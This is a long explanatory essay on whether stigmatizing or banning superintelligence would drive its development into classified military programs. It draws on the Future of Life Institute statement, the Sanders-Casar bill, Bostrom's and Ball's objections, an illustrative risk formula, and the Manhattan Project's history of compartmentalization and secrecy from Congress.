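# Would stigmatizing superintelligence drive its development into classified government programs?

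## What is being stigmatized, and who fears that it would go secret?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they intend to build it within the coming decade. A movement of scientists, campaigners and politicians wants to stop them, and part of that movement hopes to make the work shameful as well as illegal. Some critics reply that this would backfire because military or intelligence agencies will build superintelligence in secret if private companies can no longer build it in the open.

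The companies in question are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train the most capable AI models of the day. Their work takes a great deal of compute, meaning specialized chips and the data centers that house them. A stigma is social condemnation that discourages people from taking part in, funding or defending an activity, whether or not the law forbids it. Cigarette makers, for example, are stigmatized even though their business is legal. A stigma becomes a taboo when most people treat the activity as unthinkable. A classified program is government work whose existence or content may be disclosed only to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Contractors do some of that work, so a frontier developer could join a classified program without changing owners.

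The word "superintelligence" has become ambiguous. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would from then on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. By November the federal government had adopted the term, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The six companies that signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September were therefore signing a document about AI in general, as the Center for AI Safety pointed out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Likewise, an official who promises money for "super intelligence" may mean ordinary AI software, such as a payroll chatbot.

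### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which they would lift only once most scientists agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and once the public strongly supports it.

The institute, a nonprofit, released the text in October 2025. The early signers included Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. So did researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, according to the Future of Life Institute.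 The count had passed 50,000 by late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Future of Life Institute later listed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

In March 2023 the same institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and proposed no policy. The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, places the 2025 statement between these two. On that reading, companies could keep training ordinary models and would have to stop only projects with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. The signers propose no enforcer and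 no technical threshold. Their defenders accept this and say the purpose was to show people who oppose superintelligence how many others do too.

Taken literally, the sentence covers building superintelligence, whoever does it, so a laboratory inside the National Security Agency would breach it just as OpenAI would. A classified program would also find it especially hard to meet the conditions for lifting the ban, because the public cannot buy into a project it does not know about, and a broad scientific consensus is hard to reach on results that most scientists are not allowed to read. The Future of Life Institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, is narrower. It criticizes "tech companies" for pursuing a dangerous technology without guardrails, oversight or public consent. Someone who read only the press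 release could conclude that the problem is companies, and that a government laboratory with proper oversight might be acceptable.

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the Statement, leaves less room for that reading. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he compares the threat to nuclear war but notes that a warhead cannot copy itself, improve itself or resist being shut down. He concludes that no state has an interest in any actor building such a system. He wants Britain to prohibit the work at home first, then assemble a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Browne blames the largest AI companies for the present danger, but by his argument a ministry of defence would be no safer a builder, since it could not control the result either.

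### Miller's case for shame

The signers of the Statement want a law. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks the law will not work without moral condemnation. In 2023 he predicted a public backlash that would treat AI researchers, AI companies and their funders as morally tainted. He took no position then on whether this would be good, but he has since defended stigma as a strategy.

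Miller expects stigma to work through four chokepoints. The first is talent. AI researchers are used to money and admiration, have no experience of being hated, and could move to computer games or cybersecurity without losing much income. The second is funding. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons would avoid AI too, and because disgust spreads by contact, a large corporation with a small AI laboratory might sell or close it to protect its share price. The third is suppliers, including chip makers, cloud providers, banks and landlords, which would then withdraw. The fourth is legislation, which he thinks comes fairly easily once the public is appalled. He cites the bans on chemical weapons after the First World War and on human cloning after the 1990s. He also cites cannabis as a case of the reverse, in which legalization followed as the stigma faded.

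Miller argues that regulation ultimately depends on police and soldiers who are willing to use force against people with strong reasons to disobey. He thinks they will not use force on AI developers unless they already believe that the rule is righteous, so he sees no prospect of a well-enforced ban without stigma.

This is too strong as a general account of law. Tax inspectors pursue people who have strong reasons to hide their income, though few inspectors regard a false return as evil. Miller's precedents are also mostly successes, and his critics have pointed out that cloning is an easy test because it never promised profits close to those of AI. These objections do not defeat the weaker claim that a ban on a very lucrative activity, which rivals abroad may also be pursuing, will erode faster if nobody thinks the activity is wrong.

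Miller wants society to shun the researchers, their employers and their backers. In his account the state appears mostly as the enforcer, with FBI agents and officers of China's Ministry of State Security building careers on hunting illicit developers. One commenter objected that at least one nation would come to see advanced AI as a requirement of national security. Miller answered that the United States was then the only significant player and that its companies had the duty to stop driving the race. His answer is a reasonable reply to fears of a foreign rival, but it does little to address the fear that Washington would hire the researchers whom everyone else had shunned.

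### The calls in Congress

By November 2026 some Democrats in Congress had taken up the demand for a ban. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked her party to make it a priority "on day 1" to pause advanced AI development, regulate the industry and ban superintelligence (The Standard, *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*). Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders urged what he called the new Democratic majority to pass a moratorium on data centers as well as a pause and a ban, and to "stop the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs", in remarks published by Common Dreams.

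Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, and both versions were still in committee in November. The bill had faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Trump had told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology, not rein it in.

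The bill's ban is permanent, without the Statement's two conditions for lifting it, and has a lower capability threshold. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. By the day the bill was introduced, the wording had changed to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Either version would cover systems much less capable than one that beats every human at nearly everything. The lower threshold matters for secrecy because it bans more work, including work that a defense ministry might be reluctant to give up.

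The pause, a separate provision of the House bill, would apply to systems whose training used at least 10²⁵ computing operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The bill's sponsors talk about companies, but their ban is broader. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* describes the bill's purpose as stopping "AI oligarchs", while the ban itself applies to any "person or entity". The release mentions no exemption for military or intelligence work, nor does it state that the ban would bind the armed forces. It compares the prison terms to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear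 weapons. A critic could use that comparison to argue that the ban would still allow secret government development, since American law forbids private citizens to build nuclear weapons while the government designs them in classified laboratories.

### The worry, and who holds it

Superintelligence would be worth a great deal to a state, and even a state that doubts its value may fear that a rival will build it first. The worry is that if shame or law drives companies out of the work, a military or intelligence agency could take on their researchers, chips and know-how. It could also classify the project, hiding much the same work from customers, journalists and most of the scientists who might have noticed a mistake. This argument requires both that a good part of the private work would move and that it would be more dangerous after moving, and either could be true without the other.

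The argument is familiar, but fewer published authors make this exact version of it than you might expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published related objections to halting AI development. Dean Ball, a policy writer and former White House adviser, attacked the Statement for a different reason. According to thezvi's account of the exchange, he feared that stopping superintelligence would require a global body with essentially unchecked power. His concern was concentrated authority, which can exist without secrecy. Other writers want the government to take over frontier development, so they would welcome a move into state hands.

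The bluntest versions come from forum commenters. A reader of thezvi predicted that the Statement would hold back "publicly visible" AI until secret military work, or open work in China, showed that development had continued. In an online discussion about treaties, one participant doubted that driving the work into covert military projects would make a safe outcome more likely. Another replied that militaries have good reason not to blow themselves up and that secrecy would slow them down, and the first conceded that he had not considered the advantages. These remarks are evidence that the idea circulates, but none of the commenters gave an example of it happening.

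### Stigma, ban and pause

All of those comments concern a prohibition or a treaty, and most published versions of the worry concern bans or pauses rather than stigma. A ban is a law that defines what is forbidden and sets a penalty, and officials enforce it. Legislators can include a national security exemption for military or intelligence work. A pause is a temporary halt that ends on a set date or when some condition holds, and companies can adopt one without any law. Stigma has no written text, so nobody can add an exemption to it or repeal it on a given day.

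These differences could change how much work moves into classified programs. A pause leaves teams and data centers intact and idle, so an agency could hire the teams and rent the data centers within weeks. A ban with a national security exemption makes the government the only lawful employer for people with these rare skills. Stigma of the kind Miller describes would push researchers into other fields over some years, leaving an agency fewer people to recruit. But the work would stay legal, so the agency would not need an exemption.

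Extending the worry from bans to stigma is therefore an inference, but it has some basis. If Miller is right that condemnation makes bans possible, a successful stigma will tend to lead to a ban, so whatever is true of bans becomes relevant. But his mechanism also gives a reason to doubt the worry. It depends on police and soldiers sharing the public's revulsion, and people who feel that revulsion make poor recruits for a secret program to build superintelligence. This holds only if they are revolted by the building of superintelligence itself. An officer who has learned to despise "Big Tech oligarchs" can still believe that the Air Force should have its own superintelligence.

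## By what routes could stigma move the work behind classification?

Anyone who expects stigma to drive superintelligence into secret programs is predicting five events in a row:

1. Stigma stops private companies from doing work they would otherwise have done.
2. The state still wants what the companies were building.
3. The state obtains the people and the compute.
4. The state classifies the work.
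5. The classified work is more dangerous than the private work it replaced.

If each event had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have about a one-in-three chance. A risk of that size would still be a serious objection to a campaign meant to reduce the danger, but it is much lower than people tend to assume after agreeing that every step sounds plausible.

### Where the chain could break

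The campaign might fail. Tobacco companies have been condemned for decades and still sell cigarettes, and if AI companies carry on in the same way, the work will stay where it is. Stigma might instead push the work to private firms in a country where it isn't stigmatized. That may be bad, but those firms would not be running classified programs.

The state might not want superintelligence, and Browne (2026) thinks no state should. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued similarly in a debate with Dean Ball that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark distinguishes a race for economic and military dominance, which a country wins with tools it can control, from a "suicide race" to release something it cannot control. He expects the Chinese Communist Party to stay out of the suicide race because it likes control. As evidence he repeats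 a story he attributes to Elon Musk, who is said to have warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running China. In the story, the country's first AI regulations followed within a month. The story is second-hand, and governments seldom write regulations in a month, so the meeting probably did not cause them. More useful is Tegmark's account that Mike Mullen, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, signed the Statement largely because he saw loss of control as a national security threat, whether a foreign power or a machine overthrew the government.

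This link fails only if the officials in charge share Mullen's view. An official who thinks the scientists are exaggerating will still want the program, and so will one who fears that a rival government thinks they are exaggerating. Officials may also want a weaker system, such as one that finds software flaws faster than any human team, and the early work on it would look much like early work on superintelligence.

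The state might be unable to assemble the project, because it can rent or requisition a data center but not what researchers know. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard argues that the knowledge of a handful of specific people separates a frontier laboratory from an average one, and that this expertise is spread across many specialties. If this is right, a few refusals could cripple a state program, though a few acceptances might be enough to start one.

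A government could also take over the work without hiding it. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) complain that both companies began by promising to serve humanity and ended up protecting investor value. A secret weapons laboratory would not address that complaint. The pressure to classify would come instead from officials who see the model as a weapon and do not want rivals to copy it.

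Secret work might be less dangerous than open work. One forum commenter would be delighted to see all AI research go underground, arguing that teams that cannot publish would progress much more slowly because nobody can make the next breakthrough without knowing about the last one. This argument applies better to scattered, illicit groups than to a single well-funded program, whose members could talk to one another every day.

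### An exemption for national security

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper by Bostrom (2026), gives the clearest published account of how a halt could push AI work into the military. Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and he mostly favors haste. In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so building it at once raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. He sees value in a short pause near the end of development, when developers have a system they can test, but he lists fourteen ways a pause, or the push for one, could do harm.

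One of the fourteen possibilities Bostrom lists is a pause with an exemption for national security, which would push AI work out of the civilian sector and into the military. He writes that this may lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, and a greater risk of coups and concentrated power. It may also lead to "less competent alignment efforts", where alignment is the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its builders intend. Bostrom separately lists the possibility that work goes underground or moves to less scrupulous actors. People who say that a ban would drive AI "underground" often fail to distinguish the two, though a classified program has the state's money and protection while an illegal laboratory that rents chips abroad is hiding from the state.

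Bostrom presents these as possibilities, without assigning probabilities. The exemption is plausible, since the European Union's AI Act already excludes military work. He thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems, with effective verification, might avoid militarization. But he also thinks it would raise the risk that the ban never ends and create some risk that its enforcers become a global tyranny.

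He does mention stigma, but as a different threat. He thinks a moratorium that grows out of a movement that "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence" is more likely to last too long than one that technocrats design. This fear is hard to reconcile with the fear of militarization, because if the Air Force is building superintelligence under an exemption, the work is still going on. A stigma strong enough to end the work for good would have to stop the Air Force too.

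One commenter on Bostrom's list objected that exemptions, cheating and secret development are all features of a failed pause, and that none of them is a reason to speed up. This is a fair defense of the pause campaigners want, but they do not choose the text a legislature passes, and the deciding vote may belong to a senator who will support a ban only if it exempts the Pentagon.

In another forum discussion, a critic of a pause argued that a halt to private work is probably the most that anyone could achieve. The critic considered the military's apparent absence from frontier AI lucky and fragile, and predicted that if only private work paused, defense laboratories would lead the field in about three years. In the critic's view, a further pause would then be impossible because it would require a treaty against secret military research.

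The critic gave no calculation for the three years. The prediction is also less alarming than it sounds, because "the frontier" only means the most advanced AI at the time. A slow defense laboratory will eventually overtake companies that have paused, but the world could still have much weaker AI at that point than it would have had without the pause. The argument is stronger about what happens next, because a government that secretly holds the lead has little reason to negotiate it away.

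### A sanctioned place to build

Ball's objection to the Statement would apply even if the ban had no exemptions. The Statement would keep the ban in place until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe. In his debate with Tegmark, Ball said researchers can't settle that without building at least large parts of the system and studying them in a constrained setting. If the law forbids building, he argued, only a "specially sanctioned group" can do the research, and it will have a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel of some kind". Ball had earlier called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*. He pointed out that governments already have armies and police.

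Tegmark replied that the law could work like drug approval. A company would have to persuade independent experts that the harms were acceptably small, and the state would not need its own laboratory. He cited nuclear reactors, whose builders must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before starting construction.

The reactor example does not fully answer Ball, whose point is that nobody can yet make that calculation for superintelligence. Engineers can make it for a reactor from known physics before construction begins. Tegmark was also defending a milder position than the sentence his institute published, which prohibits development as well as release. Still, aSafety condition like his does not by itself require a government monopoly, because regulators could license several private laboratories to build the parts that need testing.

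In an earlier exchange recorded by thezvi, Ball said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever, because his concern was the "until proven safe" condition. thezvi doubts that he would have kept quiet, but the reasoning holds either way, since a permanent ban doesn't need an official laboratory to find out when it can end. Ball's objection therefore has much less force against the bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, whose ban has no end condition, and even less against a taboo, which gives nobody an official reason to build superintelligence.

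A sanctioned laboratory could in principle publish everything it learned, but it would put the world's most capable system under government control, where officials could classify it with an order.

### The last respectable employer

Geoffrey Miller's four chokepoints work on companies because companies need other people's goodwill, which a military agency needs less. Congress funds the agency, so it has no investors to shun it. A bank that drops OpenAI out of embarrassment may still serve the Pentagon. Legislators can also exempt the agency from whatever law the public demands.

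The last route is talent, and stigma could push researchers either away from the work or into government. A researcher whose neighbors have come to despise the job might leave to work on computer games, as Miller expects, or might do the same job for an agency and call it national defense. Moving to an agency is easier if the campaign has mostly been about greed, because someone on a government salary is harder to accuse of profiteering.

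A whole company could also move into classified work. If it had lost its investors and ordinary customers, it would have good reason to take defense contracts, and its staff could stay where they were. But it would then depend on the Department of War for nearly all its revenue, so it could no longer refuse the department's demands as a company with many other customers can. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* opens with such a dispute, the open confrontation in early 2026 between Anthropic and the department over the military use of AI. Schneier and Sanders imagine the state stepping in when markets reject the companies, though markets could reject them for poor profits alone, without stigma.

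The researchers who moved to classified work would mostly be those whom the warnings had failed to persuade. If nine in ten researchers left the field and the rest joined a classified program, only a small part of the work would move, but the people doing it might take fewer precautions than the colleagues who left. A few might join because they were worried and wanted someone careful on the project, but a campaign that treats every builder as tainted gives such people a strong reason to stay away.

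### Warnings that invite a takeover

Public alarm could also persuade a government to take control. The closest recent parallel is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Sanders announced on 2 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund. Americans would get dividends, voting rights and representation on company boards, Fortune (2026) reported.

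Three days later David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI and crypto czar, attacked the plan on X. "Nationalization of AI will accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward," he wrote. He blamed the plan's popularity on the heads of the AI companies. In a post that Gizmodo (2026) reproduced, he said Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI were starting to retreat from their predictions of massive job losses, but "the damage to public trust is done". He said he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax". Trump, meanwhile, hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

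Sacks is right that frightening claims from an industry could lead voters to want the state in charge of it. But his example gives little support to the fear of secret programs. The claims were about jobs and came from the industry's own leaders, and the proposed remedy was a fund with public board members. A company with such a board would probably face more outside scrutiny than it does now.

Bostrom describes a more direct danger, that a push for a pause could draw attention to the technology's strategic importance and so intensify competition between states. In the debate, Tegmark called superintelligence "vastly more powerful in terms of the downside than hydrogen bombs". Officials might take that as a reason to forbid it or as a reason to get it first. Tegmark hopes they will want to forbid it. He imagines national security staff hearing Amodei's phrase about a "country of geniuses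 in the data center" and adding that country to their list of threats.

It is hard to attribute much of this to stigma, however. Amodei runs one of the companies, and his phrase would reach the Pentagon without any campaigners. The Cairo Review ties a possible takeover to how Washington and Beijing perceive the risk and to leaps in the technology, which officials can observe directly as customers. Campaigners may lead a government to take notice sooner, but they are not the only people drawing its attention.

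### Hiding what a norm forbids

The remaining route starts with a government that is already developing advanced AI, so no private work has to move. If the rest of the world decides that developing it is disgraceful, the government can stop or hide the work, as the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons after signing the 1972 convention against them.

Bostrom expects an international pause to tempt states to cheat, which he describes as a prisoner's dilemma. When two states agree to stop, a state that cheats gains a decisive lead if the other complies and avoids falling behind if the other cheats too. Both therefore cheat, and they do it in covert programs because open cheating would bring condemnation and retaliation.

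That reasoning holds only if the winner gets something worth having. If both governments believe, as Browne and Tegmark do, that a superintelligence would escape its owner, then they expect cheating to ruin the cheater, and the dilemma disappears. Whether stigma leads to restraint or concealment therefore depends on whether officials fear the superintelligence itself, which gives them a reason to stop, or only embarrassment, which will lead them to hide the work better.

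A strong norm makes a program harder to run, because recruits are scarce and any of them might talk to a journalist. It also makes exposure more damaging. The likely result is fewer but better hidden programs. This route fits stigma most naturally of the five, because an agency that breaks a taboo has to hide the program itself, while one with a legal exemption can admit that its program exists and classify only the details.

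### How much displacement would make stigma backfire?

The risk from displaced work depends on both how much work moves and how dangerous that work is. A simple formula shows how the two combine, using numbers invented for illustration.

Set the danger from private development at 1 before stigma takes hold. Let stigma stop a share *s* of that development, which leaves a danger of 1 − *s*. Of the work that stops, a share *d* reappears in classified programs because of the stigma. Call this the displacement share. Each unit of the reappearing work is *m* times as dangerous as the private work it replaces, so *m* is its relative danger. The displaced work therefore adds *s* × *d* × *m*, and the total is:

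Risk = 1 − *s* + *s·d·m*

This equals 1 − *s*(1 − *d·m*), so the risk rises above its starting value of 1 only if *d·m* is greater than 1. The size of *s* affects how much good or harm stigma does, but not whether it backfires. Of the five events, the company's decision to stop determines *s*; the state's desire, resources and secrecy determine *d*; and the quality of the classified work determines *m*.

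Suppose stigma stops half of private development and classified work is twice as dangerous as private work. The total risk falls to 0.8 times its original level if 30% of the stopped work reappears in classified programs, and rises to 1.1 times if 60% does. The table gives other values and the relative danger at which stigma would make no difference.

| Displacement share (*d*) | Risk if *s* = 0.5 and *m* = 2 | Relative danger needed to break even |
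|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 1 |

In a complete takeover, all private work stops and resumes in classified programs, so *s* and *d* both equal 1 and the risk equals *m*. If classified work is no more dangerous than private work, stigma cannot increase the risk in this model, however much of the work moves.

People will disagree about *m* partly because they fear different things. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, and said his nightmare was tyranny. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if superintelligence remains unregulated. Someone with Ball's fears might give a government monopoly a very high *m* even if its engineers were excellent. Someone with Tegmark's fears would mainly want to know whether those engineers were more likely than OpenAI's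 to lose control.

The formula also assumes that half as much development is half as dangerous, which is probably wrong. If one successful project is enough to cause a catastrophe, closing four companies out of five may only delay it. But closing just half the companies may remove nearly all the danger if superintelligence takes more money than any remaining project can raise.

Rival states are also missing. If Chinese officials suspected that an American taboo was cover for a secret program, they might speed up their own work, or slow down if they had been racing only to keep pace. An alarmed government could also spend more than the companies ever did, and a displacement share would not capture the excess because it cannot exceed 1.

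Classified work counts as displaced only if it would not have happened without stigma, and the easiest mistake is to count all of it. Suppose companies are doing 100 units of work, stigma stops 50, and classified programs are then found to be doing 30. The displacement share appears to be 0.6, and if classified work is twice as dangerous, the risk is 1.1. But if the military would have done 20 of those units anyway, stigma moved only 10, so the displacement share is 0.2 and the risk is 0.7. An observer who forgot to subtract the 20 would conclude that stigma had increased the danger, when it had reduced it by 30 percent.

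## What does the Manhattan Project show?

The Manhattan Project was the American effort, with British help, to build atomic bombs during the Second World War. It moved a new and dangerous science from universities into guarded government sites, so people who worry about a secret superintelligence program often have it in mind. Historians can now see how secrecy affected the project's decisions, which makes it useful evidence about relative danger. But it provides almost no evidence about displacement, because nobody had stigmatized atomic research before the government took it over.

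### From open physics to the Army

At the start of 1939, nuclear physics was an open science. Two chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, just before Christmas 1938, and physicists were discussing it at a conference in Washington by late January, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). Each fission releases neutrons that can split more nuclei. This chain reaction can supply power if it runs slowly or cause an explosion if it runs fast enough.

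Leo Szilard, the Hungarian refugee physicist who first thought of the chain reaction, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on fission so that Germany could not use their results. American scientists refused at first, and World History Encyclopedia's *Restricted Data*, a review of historian Alex Wellerstein's book of that name, calls the effort "quixotic". The outbreak of war changed many minds. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most scientists to hold back papers on uranium fission, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. When researchers at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December, they wrote to the *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war, as Bernstein notes in *Secrets*.

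This voluntary silence is the closest thing to a stigma in the project's early history, since scientists enforced it on one another without a law. But the norm was only against publishing the research, and physicists lost no respect for doing the work itself.

President Roosevelt had set up a small uranium committee in October 1939, after receiving a letter that Albert Einstein signed and Szilard helped to write. In June 1940 a new civilian body under the engineer Vannevar Bush took over the committee. According to the Nuclear Museum, Bush blocked further articles on uranium, as Szilard had wanted, and barred foreign-born scientists from the committee, which excluded Szilard. In the summer of 1942 Bush recommended a crash program under the Army Corps of Engineers, and Roosevelt agreed. The program's leaders wanted the Army in charge partly because they thought it could keep secrets best.

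Nuclear scientists began keeping their work secret themselves, two years before the Army took it over. People who fear that stigma would push superintelligence into classified programs usually imagine the state acquiring the work first and then classifying it.

They did so because of the war. In his encyclopedia article *The Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein writes that in 1942 the Americans genuinely believed they were in a race with Germany. They were mistaken, because the German army had reviewed the question early that year, judged a bomb feasible but too slow and expensive to affect the war, and settled for a small reactor program. Wellerstein thinks the Americans could easily have done the same if British scientists had not pressed them. He also points out that Bush took the matter straight to Roosevelt, who approved a vast program apparently without consulting anyone else. Wellerstein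 argues that if more people had taken part in the decision, they might well have delayed or avoided the program.

Stigma could not have pushed atomic bomb development out of companies and into the Manhattan Project, because no company had been building a bomb. DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman came in as contractors to build or run the plants.

The project's origin shows that fear of a rival can lead a government to start a secret program, even when stigma plays no part and the rival has already given up.

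### Three years and two billion dollars

The government spent about $15 million on fission research between 1939 and 1941. In 1944 the Army spent that much every six days. Bush and his colleague James Conant had recommended a $400 million program, but the project cost about $2 billion during the war.

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, as Wellerstein (2013) reports in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, using the project's personnel records. Turnover was high, and on the construction site at Hanford, in Washington State, about a fifth of the workforce turned over every month. Wellerstein estimates that around 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945. Most of them built or ran the plants at Hanford, which made plutonium, and at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed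 the bomb, had only about 2,500 people at the end of the war.

The first test, code-named Trinity, took place on 16 July 1945, about three years after the Army took over. No country has built an atomic bomb faster since. But General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the project, had priority access to the country's labor and materials during a world war, and a peacetime program could not count on such access.

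### Need to know

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". His rule was that each person should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else. Managers divided plant blueprints so that nobody could work out the whole from one part, and split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Spotlight*, Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and learned only that it was secret. Operators at one uranium plant turned dials all day without knowing that they were steering streams of uranium. Officials gave workers there a plausible but false account of the process.

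The Manhattan Project restricted what scientists at different laboratories could tell each other. In June 1943 Groves, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, approved a list of what the two laboratories could share. The agreement excluded production reactors, weapons and timetables, and named the individuals who could do the talking. The most sensitive matters could be discussed only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago. One forum commenter has argued that the project is a misleading example for secret AI research because it employed so many of the West's physicists, and let them talk so freely among themselves, that it hardly needed outside review. This is partly true of Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer held a regular colloquium at which scientists could discuss the whole problem, but it is wrong about the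 project overall.

People on the project disagreed about whether compartmentalization harmed the work. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Szilard told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said nobody had realized that enough light uranium could be made for a bomb, because the people who knew the two halves of the answer worked in different compartments. Groves believed that compartments sped up the work by making people "stick to their knitting".

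Szilard's estimate of eighteen months is a guess by a man who loathed the system, and the project's record speed makes it hard to believe that secrecy crippled it. James Franck, another refugee physicist, is a better witness because he thought the Army had been right to be unrelenting. Even so, he described the wasted talent and lost time as a "stiff price" for the country. If compartmentalization can keep useful ideas from the people who need them, it can also keep warnings from them.

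### What Congress knew

Groves applied the same rule to Congress, under which members had no right to know about the project merely because they funded it. In June 1943, investigators from Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in defense spending began asking about land purchases near Pasco, Washington, for what became the Hanford site. Groves had Secretary of War Henry Stimson ask Truman to leave the site alone. Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility, according to OSTI's *Harry Truman*, an Energy Department history. The committee also decided at one point to visit the site, but the War Department refused. According to the Nuclear Museum, Truman did not learn what the project was until April 1945, when Roosevelt's death made him president.

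In its first years, the project used money that Congress had approved for the Army's engineers in general. By early 1944 it needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, too much to hide that way, so Roosevelt sent Stimson and Bush to brief the leaders of both parties. They told three members of the House in February and four senators in June. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the reporter Catie Edmondson says Congress then approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production". She read the floor debates on the bill and found that nobody asked what the phrase meant.

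In February 1945, Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation of the Manhattan Project. He had heard rumors of waste, and the War Department had already talked him out of one visit. Patterson, Stimson's deputy, describes his response in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). He told Engel and two colleagues that the project was the department's most secret and most important, and that he did not know its nature himself. He also reproached Engel for dictating a letter about it to a stenographer. By then the project employed 120,000 people and had spent $1.2 billion.

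Engel eventually got his tour in May 1945, when he and four other congressmen spent two days at Oak Ridge with Groves as their guide. They came home convinced that the money had been well spent. Engel's persistence forced the project to account for its cost, but nothing else, and only two months before the Trinity test.

Newspapers were even less of a check. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and, as camouflage or caution, ytterbium and hafnium. Editors complied voluntarily. Later that year a *Washington Post* columnist reported that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington State, and the censors got the story withdrawn before it had spread far. Much of this deference was due to the war. The press has no such agreement today, although a classified program's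 budget could still go through Congress under a dull name.

### What Soviet agents knew

The Manhattan Project did not deserve its reputation as the "best-kept secret of the war", a phrase that Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) puts in quotation marks in a chapter title. American counterintelligence officers knew by February 1943 that the Soviet Union was getting information from the project's laboratory at Berkeley, four months before Stimson asked Truman to stop asking questions.

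The officers broke up the Berkeley ring and later one in Chicago, but they missed the worst leaks. At Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, and David Greenglass, an Army sergeant, passed on details of the bomb itself. Project investigators learned of this spying only after the war. They never found any German spies.

The secrecy achieved its main purpose, which was to keep the bomb from Germany and Japan. It also kept the project almost completely hidden from Congress and the American public, but it failed against the Soviet Union, the one foreign power that tried hard to learn about it. If a secret superintelligence program leaked in the same way, Chinese officials might learn enough to race against it while American voters still knew too little to object.

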